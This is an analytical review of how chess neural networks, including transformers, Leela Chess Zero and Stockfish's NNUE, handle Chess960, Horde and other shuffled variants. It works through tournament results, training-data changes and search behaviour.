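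A wide spread in the opponents' ratings could explain the contradiction. If 35% of the opponents were rated 1300 and the rest 2440, their average would be 2041 and a 1571 player would score about 29%, almost entirely against the weaker group. The network may have faced such a mixture, but Mészáros and colleagues publish only the average. The implied rating is also hard to accept literally, because it would make the network 360 points stronger in Chess960 than in standard bullet, while the tournament shows a large loss.

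The higher share of human opponents is also a problem. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues was rated much higher against humans than against bots. They suspect this is partly because bots punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. If the same is true here, playing more humans in Chess960 would have raised the rating and hidden some of the loss in strength. Even the percentiles suggest a small decline, since a rating of 1550 was above 48.5% of Lichess players in standard bullet, while 1571 was above only 42.9% in Chess960.

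The tournament is better evidence than the Lichess ratings because the opponents were the same in both games. Its results suggest that the network loses substantial strength against engines. The Lichess ratings don't establish how much strength it loses against people.

These results also can't show that a larger network copes better than the small one, which lost 515 points on Lichess, because the two networks differ in more than size. The network of Mészáros and colleagues has 30 times as many parameters as the small one but is weaker in standard chess, so it has less strength to lose. Its training target may be one reason it is weaker. In a separate experiment, Ruoss and colleagues compared networks of 9 million parameters trained on the same games, and the one trained to evaluate every move came out 492 Elo points ahead of the one trained to copy the best move.

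### Capturing everything in Horde

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and wins by checkmate as in standard chess. Black starts with the usual pieces in their usual places, but wins by capturing everything White has instead of by checkmate. The network was not trained on any positions without a white king or with more than eight white pawns.

Mészáros and colleagues matched the network against five weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish, a form of Stockfish that supports many variants. The network came last, scoring 15%. They write that it won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black, but the second number appears to be a mistake. Their results table shows White winning 205 of the games in which the network had Black, and there were no draws, so the network won the other 45. That gives it 76 wins in 500 games, which matches the reported 15%.

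They take the better result with Black as a sign that the network plays better with a new goal than with 36 pawns. However, Black has the easier side in this tournament. In the 1,000 games that the versions of Fairy-Stockfish played against each other, Black won 613. The weakest version is a useful comparison because it played the same four stronger opponents as the network:

| Wins in 200 games against levels 1 to 4 | As White | As Black |
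|---|---|---|
| Fairy-Stockfish level 0 | 11 | 54 |
| Transformer | 20 | 24 |

The network did at least as well as this engine with the pawns, but as Black it won less than half as many games as the engine did. The engine accounts for Black's need to capture all of White's pieces, and the network doesn't. This suggests that the new goal hurt the network more than the unfamiliar army did, although the two players may differ in other ways.

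The network captured many white pawns, and Mészáros and colleagues describe it as learning that capturing is advantageous. But its weights never changed, so it can't have learned this while playing Horde. It brought the preference from standard chess, where taking undefended pieces is usually good because the side with more material tends to win. In Horde, the same moves also serve Black's goal, so the captures don't show whether the network understood that goal or was still playing standard chess.

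A better test would use positions where the two goals favour different moves. Another would replace one of the 36 pawns with a white king and have the same network play Black under standard rules. If the network captured just as often, its captures in Horde wouldn't be evidence that it had adapted. Mészáros and colleagues don't report either test.

On Lichess, the network's Horde rating was 1178, higher than that of only 8.4% of players. The doubts about its Chess960 rating apply here too, but the tournament results also indicate that it plays Horde badly.

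### Replies and later tests

Mészáros and colleagues first presented their results as evidence that chess transformers can combine familiar rules in new situations. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a more cautious title, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*. Its abstract describes the network's reasoning about rules as robust and its strategic reasoning as "more limited". That description fits the evidence better, because in Chess960 the network's playing strength fell much more than its rate of legal moves.

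*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) objects that a fairly small, specialised network may reveal little about large language models. The study asked general-purpose models for the best move in well-known opening positions, in positions after ten random moves by each side, and in positions with pieces placed at random. When GPT-5 used very little reasoning and wrote its moves as start and finish squares, 97% of its moves were legal in the opening positions, 79% in the positions after random moves, and 35% in the positions with randomly placed pieces. With moderate reasoning, these figures rose to 100%, 100% and 87.6%.

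By contrast, at least 90% of the chess transformer's moves were legal in every set of test positions. The difference is partly due to the positions. In 54% of the random positions, the player to move was in check, which rules out most moves, and most of the illegal moves in the random set came from these positions. In the chess transformer's most extreme test, it was never in check because its opponent had only a king. But Pleiss and colleagues found that illegal moves became more common in unfamiliar positions even without check. Training on hundreds of millions of positions with legal answers probably teaches a network the rules more reliably than training on general text does, at least compared with the language models in this study, which newer ones have since replaced.

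*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) casts doubt on puzzles as a measure of understanding. Tang trained a 25-million-parameter network on positions and best moves, much as Mészáros and colleagues did. It beat chess-trained language models with 3 billion and 4 billion parameters on puzzles. Tang argues that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of such models. If so, the good results of Mészáros and colleagues' transformer on unusual puzzles may also come mostly from familiar tactical patterns, which an extra queen elsewhere on the board need not disrupt. These patterns are less useful in a whole game played from a shuffled start.

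The closest substitute for the test that Horde lacks uses atomic chess, in which a capture also blows up the pieces next to it. In *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, Co and Konuganti select positions where the habits of standard chess conflict with this rule, for example because a tempting capture would destroy the player's own king. In a related paper, *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, they tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on such positions. The models' moves lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much winning probability under atomic rules as under standard rules in the same positions. More reasoning reduced the losses under atomic rules, but they remained larger than those under standard rules.

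Some of this gap is expected, because the researchers chose positions where standard habits fail and because mistakes may do more damage when pieces explode. But *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* reports that the effect isn't visible without this selection. The same paper describes models that correctly work out why a move fails under the atomic rule and then play it anyway. These models had read the new rule and could reason about it before moving, while the chess transformer had no description of the variant and no chance to reason about it.

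The same kind of selection would make the Chess960 counts much more informative. One could keep only the starting positions in which d4 and c4 are both clearly worse than the best move, and check how often the network still plays them. If it mostly switched to a better move, its preference would be a default that does little harm, used when several moves are about equally good. If it kept playing d4 and c4, the habit would weaken its play from the first move.

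## Leela Chess Zero in Chess960

Unlike the transformers tested on Chess960, Leela Chess Zero, the open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, uses search, which can correct the network's errors before the engine moves. It has played Chess960 against the world's strongest engines, at least once with a network that one of its developers described as not adapted to the variant.

### Castling rights without a rook

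Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* describes an input of 112 planes that largely follows AlphaZero's. It includes castling rights, which AlphaZero's format encodes as four yes-or-no signals that don't identify the rook. These signals are enough in standard chess, because White can castle kingside only with the rook that started on h1.

In Chess960 the same input can describe two different situations. Suppose White's king is on e1, the rooks are on f1 and h1, g1 is empty, and White still has the right to castle towards the g-file but not towards the c-file. If one rook started on f1 and the other moved from a1 to h1, White can castle by moving the king to g1 and leaving the f1 rook where it is. If one rook started on h1 and the other moved from a1 to f1, White can't castle yet, because the h1 rook would have to land on an occupied square. The pieces and the four castling signals are identical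 in both cases. The input also contains the seven previous positions, but the rook from a1 may have moved before those.

Such positions are rare. Every Chess960 game starts with exactly one rook on each side of the king, so at first the signals are clear to anyone who knows the variant's rules. The more common difficulty is that a network trained on standard chess has only seen these signals switched on with the king on e1 and the rook in the corner. It has never had to judge the value of the right to castle with, for example, the king on b1 and a rook on c1.

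The engine limits the network's errors because it searches only moves that are legal in Chess960. Castling also puts the king and rook on the same squares as in standard chess, so once the search has tried it, the network evaluates a fairly familiar position. The network is more likely to misjudge castling that hasn't happened yet, for example whether an exposed king can still escape.

Leela's developers addressed the input problem in version 0.25 in spring 2020. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* announced the last pieces needed for Chess960 support and said that training could begin. According to notes quoted in *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, the new training data could use the existing input format, a variant that encodes Chess960 castling, or an extension that gives equivalent positions the same input. A plane has 64 cells, so it can mark a rook's square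 instead of being entirely on or off.

Dietrich Kappe pointed out in the thread that some Leela bots on Lichess already played Chess960 with version 0.24. The change therefore mattered mainly for training. Existing networks couldn't benefit from the extra information because they hadn't been trained to use it.

### One day of Chess960 training

Leela's users had been asking for Chess960 training since 2018. In *Would LC0 learn faster (and gain "deeper chess comprehension") using Chess960?*, Kirkpatrick (2018) suspected that always starting from the same position would teach the network false rules. If taking a free pawn with the queen often led to a trapped queen in standard openings, the network might tend to avoid such captures in all positions, and then learn a long list of exceptions instead of the better general rule.

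Another user replied that training already adds random noise to the policy, so the network would keep trying such captures and learn to make them once they worked. Kirkpatrick answered that this might not be enough if the better approach required several unusual moves in a row. In July, *An appeal for a test cycle of training Leela using chess960* asked for a run of one or two million games. One objection was that the project relied on donated computing and didn't have enough for such a run. Neither discussion led to an experiment.

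The developers trained a small Chess960 network in 2020, but only to test their implementation. Karlson Pfannschmidt announced it in the April thread as network 712574 and warned that the run was very small and at an early stage. He recommended trying it against weaker engines.

A tester found network 712574 "pretty weak" compared with Leela's play in standard chess. He then ran network 591226, trained on standard chess, as a baseline and sent the first results to CCRL, a computer-chess rating list with a separate table for Chess960. The thread gives no scores for either network. Another user objected that the comparison was unfair because 712574 had trained for only a day.

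*Networks and Runs*, a guide to the project's networks, supports the objection. It says that the first digits of a network's number identify its training run, and that odd-numbered runs are experiments with much smaller networks. By that rule, both of these networks came from experimental runs, so even the baseline was probably well below Leela's full strength. No properly trained Chess960 network existed, but the tester guessed that one would gain 100 to 150 Elo points over a standard network.

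### The unbeaten network of November 2020

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), organised by the chess site Chessdom, held a Chess960 event that November. Sixteen engines started in four leagues, eight advanced to two semi-leagues, and four reached a final league, whose top two played a 50-game match (Weeks, 2020, *TCEC FRC2*). The final league consisted of Leela, Stockfish, Komodo and AllieStein, another neural-network engine.

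During the final league, Nay Lin Tun (2020) wrote in *Leela doing well in chess 960 in TCEC!* that Leela was the only engine that hadn't lost a game in the whole event. He thought this refuted the "myths (or data)" that Leela would be bad at Chess960.

Leela's network, J92-330, had trained on few shuffled positions, if any. Like Leela's other tournament networks of the time, it learned from games that another network had played against itself, in this case a network from a run called T60. Some T60 games had started from an opening book that included a few Chess960 positions, until the developers dropped the book because it brought no improvement. Tilps, a Leela developer whose comments another user copied into the thread, didn't know whether J92 had learned from any of those games. He said the network was not adapted to Chess960 and was "still clueless about the specifics of FRC castling",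 such as which of the opponent's rooks could still castle.

Kai Laskos, who had run the no-castling matches between Leela networks, wrote that older networks had underperformed by more than 50 Elo points in Chess960 compared with standard chess. The figure, which doesn't cover J92, may well come from real matches, since Laskos ran many, but he posted no games, opponents or margin of error, so readers can't check it from the thread.

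Alayan Feh objected that an unbeaten run proves little if the rivals have the same handicap. The other two neural-network engines in the final league hadn't trained on Chess960 either, and Komodo was much weaker in standard chess. Birchfield (2020), in *Chess engines that are tuned/trained to chess960*, had also written that neither Stockfish nor Leela used Chess960 games in training. However, someone pointed out in reply that Stockfish's developers had used such games to tune parts of its handcrafted evaluation.

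Feh also wrote that Leela had drawn all six of its semi-league games against Ethereal and had never put Ethereal in difficulty from the opening, even though Leela was 200 points stronger on a standard-chess rating list.

A player with a 200-point rating lead is expected to score 76%, or about 4.6 points from six games. Leela drew all six and scored 3. A player who scores 76% can draw at most 48% of its games, even if it never loses. At that rate, the chance of drawing six games out of six is about 1 in 80.

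That overstates the case. Feh picked out this pairing after seeing the result, and a lead measured on one rating list may shrink under the slower, more drawish conditions of a championship. Birchfield also names Ethereal among the engines whose developers did use Chess960 games, so the draws may reflect Ethereal's strength at the variant rather than any weakness in Leela. The draws are a reason for suspicion, but they don't show which explanation is right.

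Leela lost the final to Stockfish with no wins, eight losses and 42 draws. It scored 42%, equivalent to a deficit of 56 Elo points. In the standard championship match that ended a month earlier, Leela had scored 45.5% against Stockfish, a deficit of 31 points. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 3.5 percentage points between two such scores, so the final doesn't show that Leela was weaker against Stockfish in Chess960 than in standard chess.

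The result did contradict Feh's own forecast. He thought Leela might well win, because Stockfish's new evaluation network had made it much stronger in standard chess but hardly any stronger in Chess960. If he was right about Stockfish, Leela should have come closer than in the standard match, and its failure to do so would suggest that it had lost a good deal of strength too. But his premise was another forum estimate that was not based on a match.

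### How search overrules a habit

Leela uses the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero. At each step of a simulated line, it picks the move with the highest score:

Score = Q + U, where U = c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through this move. P is the probability the policy gives the move, N is the number of visits to the move, and N_total is the number of visits to the position before the move. The constant c sets how much weight the policy gets.

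The policy enters only through U, a bonus that shrinks as a move collects visits. Suppose a position has two moves. The habitual one has a probability of 0.9 and leads to equal positions, with a value of 0. The other has a probability of 0.1 but leads to better positions, with a value of 0.2. Let c be 2, and let the network value every later position correctly. The visits then divide roughly as follows:

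| Total visits | Habitual move | Better move |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 | 68 | 32 |
| 400 | 165 | 235 |
| 1,000 | 272 | 728 |
| 10,000 | 889 | 9,111 |

After 100 visits, the habitual move's score is 0 + 2 × 0.9 × √101 / 69, or about 0.262. The better move's score is 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 × √101 / 33, or about 0.261. The search always visits the move with the higher score, which keeps the two scores close. As both bonuses shrink, the scores stay close only if the habitual move's share of the visits falls. After about 250 visits in total, the better move has more visits than the habitual one, and from then on Leela would play it.

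A mistake in the value is much harder to correct. Suppose the network overrates every position after the habitual move by 0.3, perhaps because it misjudges a piece that stands on the same bad square in all of them. The search then averages 0.3 for the habitual move and 0.2 for the better one. After 10,000 visits, the better move has received only about 170. Averaging tends to cancel random errors in different positions, but it does not reduce an error that all the positions share, however many positions the search adds.

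The search can overcome an error only by reaching positions where the error disappears. *On the Road to Perfection?* gives examples from endgames with three or four pieces, where tables of perfect play show which moves are right. In one position, Leela's policy slightly preferred a drawing queen move to the winning one, 0.107 to 0.097. But the value output rated the position after the drawing move at 0.007 and the position after the winning move at 0.348, and the search favored the winning move after a few simulations. In another position, the value output was wrong too. It gave 0.914 for a king move that draws and 0.850 for one that wins, and Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to choose correctly.

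Search fixed most other mistakes more easily. With king and queen against king and rook, the strong network's first choice threw away a win or a draw in 4,011 of about 1.58 million positions. A search of 400 simulations reduced this to 46. But these endgames are short, so the search soon reaches positions that the network evaluates well. In a Chess960 opening, the pieces may stay on unfamiliar squares for more moves than the search can look ahead.

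This suggests that habits from standard chess should persist in Leela mainly where its value output is wrong. If its policy favoured d4 and c4 from every starting position, as the search-free transformer's did, a few hundred simulations could correct it wherever the value output correctly rated another pawn move higher. If the value output overrated positions with a badly placed piece, the search would repeat the mistake until the piece moved. The tester of network 712574 expected training on Chess960 to help mainly early in the game, because later positions look much like those from standard chess.

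Leela's settings also affect how quickly its search overrides the network's learned move preferences. The Leela Chess Zero project lists a policy temperature of 1.4 for its 2024 championship match against Stockfish. This setting makes the network's move probabilities more even before the search uses them. Each probability P becomes proportional to P^(1/1.4), so 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.83 and 0.17.

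Another setting has the opposite effect. AlphaZero gives an unvisited move a provisional value of 0, whereas Leela takes the average value of the current position and subtracts a penalty that grows with the combined probability of the moves already visited. Leela therefore usually takes longer to try a move with a low policy probability. This is sensible when the policy is reliable, but it delays the search in finding good moves that the policy underrates.

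### Later championships

Leela didn't reach the final of TCEC's next Chess960 event, in March 2021. Komodo's successor, KomodoDragon, beat Stockfish in that final with two wins, one loss and 47 draws (Weeks, 2021, *TCEC C960 FRC3*). KomodoDragon was the other top engine that Birchfield had said was trained on Chess960, but one extra win in 50 games is very weak evidence that the training decided the match.

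In July 2022, Ethereal returned with a network optimised for Chess960. It again drew all its games against Leela in the first stage and this time finished ahead on tiebreak. In the final league, however, Leela and Stockfish both scored heavily against it, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Fischer Random Chess final to cap quadruple crown*. The specialised network evidently did not make up for Ethereal's lower general strength, at least in that league.

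Double Fischer random chess (DFRC), in which White and Black can have different starting arrangements, is further from standard chess than Chess960 is. For the first such event, in 2022, the organisers selected 1,600 of the 921,600 possible starting positions in which four engines each gave White about a 50% chance of winning. *TCEC DFRC1* (Weeks, 2022) reports that Leela and Stockfish tied for first among 26 engines with 16 points out of 22, and that Stockfish won the final 29½ to 20½.

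These are all the finals listed in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* that Leela played against Stockfish from shuffled positions. The Elo differences are calculated from the scores. Chessdom calls the latest series FRD, or Fischer Random Double.

| Final | Date | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's score | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
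| FRC 2 | November 2020 | 0, 42, 8 | 42% | −56 |
| FRC 4 | December 2021 to January 2022 | 9, 28, 13 | 46% | −28 |
| FRC 5 | July 2022 | 13, 20, 17 | 46% | −28 |
| DFRC 1 | July to August 2022 | 9, 23, 18 | 41% | −63 |
| FRC 6 | May 2023 | 12, 23, 15 | 47% | −21 |
| DFRC 2 | May to June 2023 | 7, 33, 10 | 47% | −21 |
| FRD 1 | November to December 2023 | 10, 29, 11 | 49% | −7 |
| FRD 2 | June to July 2024 | 14, 16, 20 | 44% | −42 |
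| FRD 3 | February 2025 | 12, 25, 13 | 49% | −7 |
| FRD 4 | September to October 2025 | 14, 18, 18 | 46% | −28 |

Chessdom published this list after the standard championship that ended in April 2026, in which the newcomer Reckless took Leela's usual place in the final. The list includes no shuffled event from 2026, but it covers only events that Stockfish won, so an event with a different winner wouldn't appear.

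Leela does no worse against Stockfish from shuffled positions than in standard chess. In the nine shuffled finals since December 2021, it scored 207½ points from 450 games, or 46.1%. In its six standard championship matches against Stockfish from 2022 to 2025, it scored 264½ from 600, or 44.1%. Chance alone could easily produce this difference. Leela's results show no drop like that of Ruoss and colleagues' small search-free network.

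This still doesn't measure how much strength Leela loses in Chess960, because Stockfish may lose some too. Both engines also changed greatly between 2020 and 2025, and the organisers choose unbalanced openings for many of these matches, which affects the draw rate.

The variant Chess324 could help explain any loss of strength in shuffled positions. It keeps the kings and rooks on their usual squares and shuffles only the other pieces, separately for each side. Castling works as in standard chess, so Leela's old input represents it correctly. If a standard network trailed a network trained on shuffled positions by more in DFRC than in Chess324, the unfamiliar placement of kings and rooks would be the likely reason. If the gap were the same in both, the cause would mostly be how the standard network evaluates the other pieces. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Leela.

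### What current networks train on

Leela's current networks probably learn mainly from standard chess, but the project's public documents are inconclusive. *Networks and Runs* lists BT4-it332 as the network used in engine competitions and describes another BT4 network as trained on games from a run called test80. *Best Networks* also puts BT4-it332 first and sorts its recommendations by size and hardware, with no separate category for Chess960.

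*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe, 2024), written with the Leela team, gives the fullest account of how such a network learns. Its largest network has the same dimensions as BT4: 15 layers, each 1,024 numbers wide, with 32 attention heads. It trained on 500 million self-play games from mid-2023 to mid-2024, of about 200 positions each. The paper does not mention training on shuffled starts, and it lists "castling information" among the inputs without specifying whether this identifies the rook.

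The training data could still have included some shuffled games, as T60's briefly did. Chessdom's list gives the version of the engine that Leela used in each final but not the network, so the developers may have entered a different network for the shuffled events. It is therefore uncertain whether Leela's close results against Stockfish in 2025 came from a network trained only on standard chess.

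## Stockfish's evaluation network and the cornered bishop

Leela's network both proposes moves and evaluates positions, but Stockfish's NNUE has no policy and only evaluates positions. Any habit it carries over from standard chess must therefore be in its evaluations, where search has the most trouble correcting it. Stockfish's developers measured how much one such mistake weakened the engine in Chess960, and in 2022 they trained the network on shuffled positions.

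NNUE first appeared in programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to Stockfish's 2020 announcement, a typical chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation instead of repeating all of it. This makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor to evaluate huge numbers of positions.

The engine uses these values in an alpha-beta search. It follows lines of play to some depth, skipping those that can't change the result, and evaluates the position at the end of each. It then works backwards, assuming that White picks the continuation with the highest value and Black the one with the lowest. Leela's search averages many values, whereas alpha-beta search passes back the value of a single position at the end of the best line.

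Suppose White can choose between two moves. After the first, a white bishop stays trapped in every line the search examines. The network values the resulting positions at +0.3 pawns, though −0.5 would be right. The second move frees the bishop, and the network correctly gives +0.2, so Stockfish would play the first move. As with Leela, a deeper search helps only if it reaches positions where the error disappears, for example because the trapped bishop has cost White a pawn. Because the engine chooses the highest value, it also tends to steer towards positions the network overrates.

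### A bishop with no way out

In standard chess, White can never have a bishop on a1 behind a pawn on b2. A bishop can reach a1 only through b2, and a white pawn on b2 has been there since the start of the game, because pawns can't move backwards. The same is true of h1 and g2, and of Black's corners. A network trained only on standard games therefore has no examples of this arrangement.

In Chess960, White has a bishop in a corner in 420 of the 960 starting positions, or seven in every 16. This is one of them after White's first move, 1. b3, with White's pieces in capitals and N for a knight:

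```
8   b q n b n r k r
7   p p p p p p p p
6   . . . . . . . .
5   . . . . . . . .
4   . . . . . . . .
3   . P . . . . . .
2   P . P P P P P P
1   B Q N B N R K R

    a b c d e f g h
```

White's bishop on a1 now has an open diagonal as far as Black's pawn on g7. Black's bishop on a8 can't move until the b7 pawn does. Before 1. b3, both players had a trapped bishop, so an engine that overrated trapped bishops would have made equal errors for both sides, which would have cancelled out. Now only Black's bishop is trapped, so such an engine will underestimate White's progress.

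In standard chess, a white bishop on a1 never has its own pawn on b2, so it often controls much of the longest diagonal on the board. The network might even have learned to rate bishops on a1 highly, and could then have given the same rating to one that can't move because its own pawn is on b2. This explanation is plausible, but the developers didn't test it.

Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation had a rule for a bishop cornered behind its own pawn. A copy of the source code from about late 2022, Stockfish's *nlproject / src /evaluate.cpp*, subtracts 150 internal units for such a bishop, or 200 if something also blocks the pawn. By comparison, the middlegame penalty for a bishop with no useful squares is 47 units, and the penalty for a rook trapped by a king that can no longer castle is 110.

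### What the missing penalty cost

When Stockfish switched to NNUE in August 2020, the network's evaluation didn't include the cornered-bishop penalty. In March 2021, a developer copied it from the hand-written evaluation. Vizvezdenec (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210319-1058*, explains that the network had not learned about cornered bishops because it had not trained on Chess960 games.

The unpatched engine then played 10,000 games against the patched one from Chess960 starting positions. It won 993, lost 2,226 and drew 6,781, so its score was

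P = (993 + 6,781/2) / 10,000 ≈ 0.438

and the rating difference was

D = 400 · log₁₀(0.438 / 0.562) ≈ −43

Leaving out the penalty therefore weakened the engine by about 43 Elo points. Luck would typically shift this figure by only about 2 points. The engines used the same network and differed only in this correction, so the missing penalty almost certainly caused the gap. None of the other comparisons of playing strength in Chess960 isolates a single mistake so well.

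The cost was much higher in the positions where the penalty could apply. A bishop can only be stuck in a corner behind its own pawn if it started there, so in the other 540 starting positions the two engines should play equally well. If all 960 positions came up equally often, the unpatched engine's score x in the 420 positions with a cornered bishop satisfies

0.5625 × 0.5 + 0.4375 × x = 0.438

This gives x ≈ 0.36, a deficit of about 100 Elo points. That is slightly more than the 89 to 93 points NNUE gained over the hand-written evaluation in the developers' first standard-chess tests. A single missing fact about one piece caused this deficit, even though the engine searched every move.

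The exact form of the penalty mattered much less than having one. A week later, another developer simplified the network's correction to a single fixed amount for each cornered bishop, whether or not anything blocked the pawn. *Dev Builds » 20210327-1603* (mstembera, 2021) reports a 40,000-game match in which one version won 9,646 games and the other 9,647.

Independent tests gave less consistent results. In the forum thread *SF just got +40 ELO patch!* (Uski, 2021), Mehmet Karaman first measured a gain of 6 Elo points and later, without an opening book, a gain of 54. If the first test used a book, the book's moves may often have freed the bishop before the engines took over, which would explain the small gain. Another tester matched the patched Stockfish against Komodo Dragon, which had beaten Stockfish in a Chess960 championship final that month. Stockfish won 78 games, drew 206 and lost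 26. But the tester didn't run the same match with the unpatched version, so the score doesn't measure the effect of the patch.

Stockfish may have had this weakness for months partly because its developers couldn't easily detect it. They normally test changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers, but Fishtest didn't support Chess960 at the time, so Vizvezdenec had to test the patch locally. The penalty never applies in standard chess, so the test there could only check that the patch did no harm, such as slowing the engine down.

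Stockfish's announcement of version 14 reports a gain of about 90 Elo points in Chess960 at short time controls. The penalty for a cornered bishop probably accounts for close to half of that gain. The release also had a larger network, trained partly on positions that Leela had evaluated, and an improved search. Version 14.1 lost only one of 600 games in a Chess960 championship, according to Stockfish's announcement. Both versions came out before the developers trained the network on shuffled positions, so an engine can dominate its rivals in Chess960 and still have a lot to gain from such training.

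### Training on shuffled positions

In July 2022, the developers took a more general approach, further training an existing network on a mixture of their previous best data and positions from Double Fischer random games. The July network is between a transferred network and a retrained one. Keeping the older data presumably helped it stay strong in standard chess.

The site Next Chess Move, which tests development versions of Stockfish, carries the developers' results. These are the new network's results against the old one, from Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-3c0054ea9860.nnu*, with the two standard-chess gains calculated from the scores:

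| Game | Time control | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | Short | 36,614 | 62,242 | 36,152 | 1.2 |
| Standard chess | Long | 8,007 | 13,108 | 7,749 | 3.1 |
| Chess960 | Short | 2,007 | 6,841 | 1,152 | 29.8 |
| Chess960 | Long | 1,192 | 8,082 | 726 | 16.2 |
| DFRC | Short | 2,984 | 5,609 | 1,407 | 55.3 |
| DFRC | Long | 2,215 | 6,743 | 1,042 | 40.9 |

The four results from shuffled positions have margins of error between 2.5 and 3.9 points, so the gains are real. The network also passed both of its standard-chess tests, so it evidently learned to evaluate shuffled positions without losing what it had learned from standard ones.

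The developers attribute the gains in Chess960 and DFRC to the new data, but they also changed the loss function, the formula that measures the network's errors during training. The new version converts evaluations into winning chances more accurately, which could have improved the network in every variant. But the gain in standard chess was only 1 to 3 points, so the loss function alone is unlikely to explain the gains of 30 to 55 points in Chess960 and DFRC at the short time control. The gains also increase as the starting positions become less like standard chess, as one would expect if the data were the main cause.

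A network trained with the new loss function and no DFRC data would settle the question, but the developers didn't report one. Their next network, on 13 July, used the same training data and a slightly different loss function. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20220713-1601* (2022) gives only standard-chess results for it.

Cornered bishops may partly explain why the gain was larger in DFRC. White and Black get their arrangements independently, so at least one side has a cornered bishop in about 68% of starting positions (1 − (9/16)²), compared with 44% in Chess960. Often only one side has one, and any error in evaluating that bishop then affects the game from the first move instead of cancelling out.

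Other patterns probably matter too. If the hand-written penalty was still active during these tests, it already helped the old network with cornered bishops, so at least part of the new network's advantage must have come from something else. The developers didn't publish results by starting position, which would show whether the gains came from cornered bishops, unusual king positions or other patterns.

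### Does more thinking time make up for it?

The gains were smaller at the longer time control, falling from 29.8 to 16.2 points in Chess960 and from 55.3 to 40.9 in DFRC. Fishtest's long control normally gives each player six times as much time. The gains may have shrunk because a deeper search corrects more of the old network's mistakes.

The wins and losses give little support to this explanation. If a longer search mainly helped the old network with shuffled positions, its losses should have fallen by a larger share than the new network's. In DFRC, both fell by 26%. In Chess960, the old network's losses fell by 41% and the new one's by 37%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

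The draw rate changed most between the two time controls, rising from 68% to 81% in Chess960 and from 56% to 67% in DFRC. Elo depends on the average score, and draws pull that towards 50%. If the new network had won the same share of decisive games at both time controls and only the draw rate had changed, its gain at the long control would have been about 18 points in Chess960 and 41 in DFRC, close to the actual 16.2 and 40.9.

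The developers' tests also count pairs of games played from the same starting position with colours reversed. In Chess960, the new network won about 2.1 times as many pairs as it lost at both time controls. In DFRC, this ratio rose from 3.0 at the shorter time control to 3.6 at the longer one. If better search makes up for the old network's lack of training, the ratio should move closer to 1.

Another measure, normalised Elo, divides a player's advantage by how much the results vary, so it's less sensitive to the draw rate. It fell from 59 to 44 in Chess960 but only from 97 to 93 in DFRC. Search may therefore have helped somewhat in Chess960, but probably hardly at all in DFRC. The short tests used a slightly different scaling of the network's output, so they weren't perfectly comparable with the long ones.

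More time clearly helped both networks make fewer decisive mistakes. But within this range of time controls, there's little evidence that more time reduced the old network's particular disadvantage in shuffled positions.

### The penalty disappears

By about late 2022, around the time of version 15.1, Stockfish's source code no longer added the cornered-bishop penalty to the network's value. For that release, Stockfish announced that it had extended the training data to include Chess960 positions. The penalty remained in the hand-written evaluation, which Stockfish still used when one side had a very large material advantage and more than seven pieces, including kings and pawns, were left on the board.

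The network had probably learned to recognise cornered bishops, which made the correction unnecessary. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A direct test would be to add the old penalty to the new network and see whether the penalty still helps in the 420 affected positions.

The developers later deleted the hand-written evaluation. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reports that it made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code and that removing it weakened the engine by only about 2 Elo points. The tests included no separate results for Chess960. Version 16.1 was the first release without the hand-written evaluation, according to Stockfish, and since then the engine has relied on its networks alone to evaluate a cornered bishop.

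### Minic and Komodo Dragon

For two other engines, developers removed Chess960 games from a network's training data or added them. Both changes coincided with other changes, so the results are harder to interpret than those of the March 2021 test.

The developer of Minic released version 3.07 in May 2021 and reported that it was 30 Elo points stronger than its predecessor in standard chess. A tester then ran 500 Chess960 games and found it 95 points weaker. The developer explained in the forum thread *Minic version 3* (Szots, 2021) that the previous network had trained on "a good proportion of FRC data", but the new one hadn't. He at first doubted that the loss could be so large, but his own tests confirmed that the older version was stronger in Chess960.

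A gain in standard chess therefore hid a large loss in Chess960, much as it had when Stockfish switched to NNUE. But the two Minic networks differed in other ways besides the absence of Chess960 games. The new one learned from data that an earlier network had helped create, and the developer had adjusted the scaling of its output. With 500 games, luck could also shift the result by more than ten points.

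Version 3.08 is a somewhat better comparison. Its network was about as strong as the previous one in standard chess but much stronger in Chess960. The developer had promised a better Chess960 network, so he probably put Chess960 games back into the training data. He gave no figures and didn't describe what else he changed.

Komodo Dragon appeared in November 2020 with a network trained partly on Chess960 games. Larry Kaufman, one of Komodo's developers, reports in *Dragon by Komodo Chess* (2020) that it beat its predecessor, Komodo 14.1, by about 200 Elo points in a long Chess960 match. He cited the Chess960 training as a reason to believe the result was "not just a fluke".

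However, the predecessor had no NNUE network. Dragon could also run with Komodo's ordinary evaluation, and Kaufman estimated that this mode was about 10 points weaker than Komodo 14.1. Nearly all of the 200 points must therefore have come from the network, but that gain includes every advantage an NNUE network has over a hand-written evaluation in any kind of chess. Measuring the contribution of the Chess960 games would require a second Dragon network trained without them.

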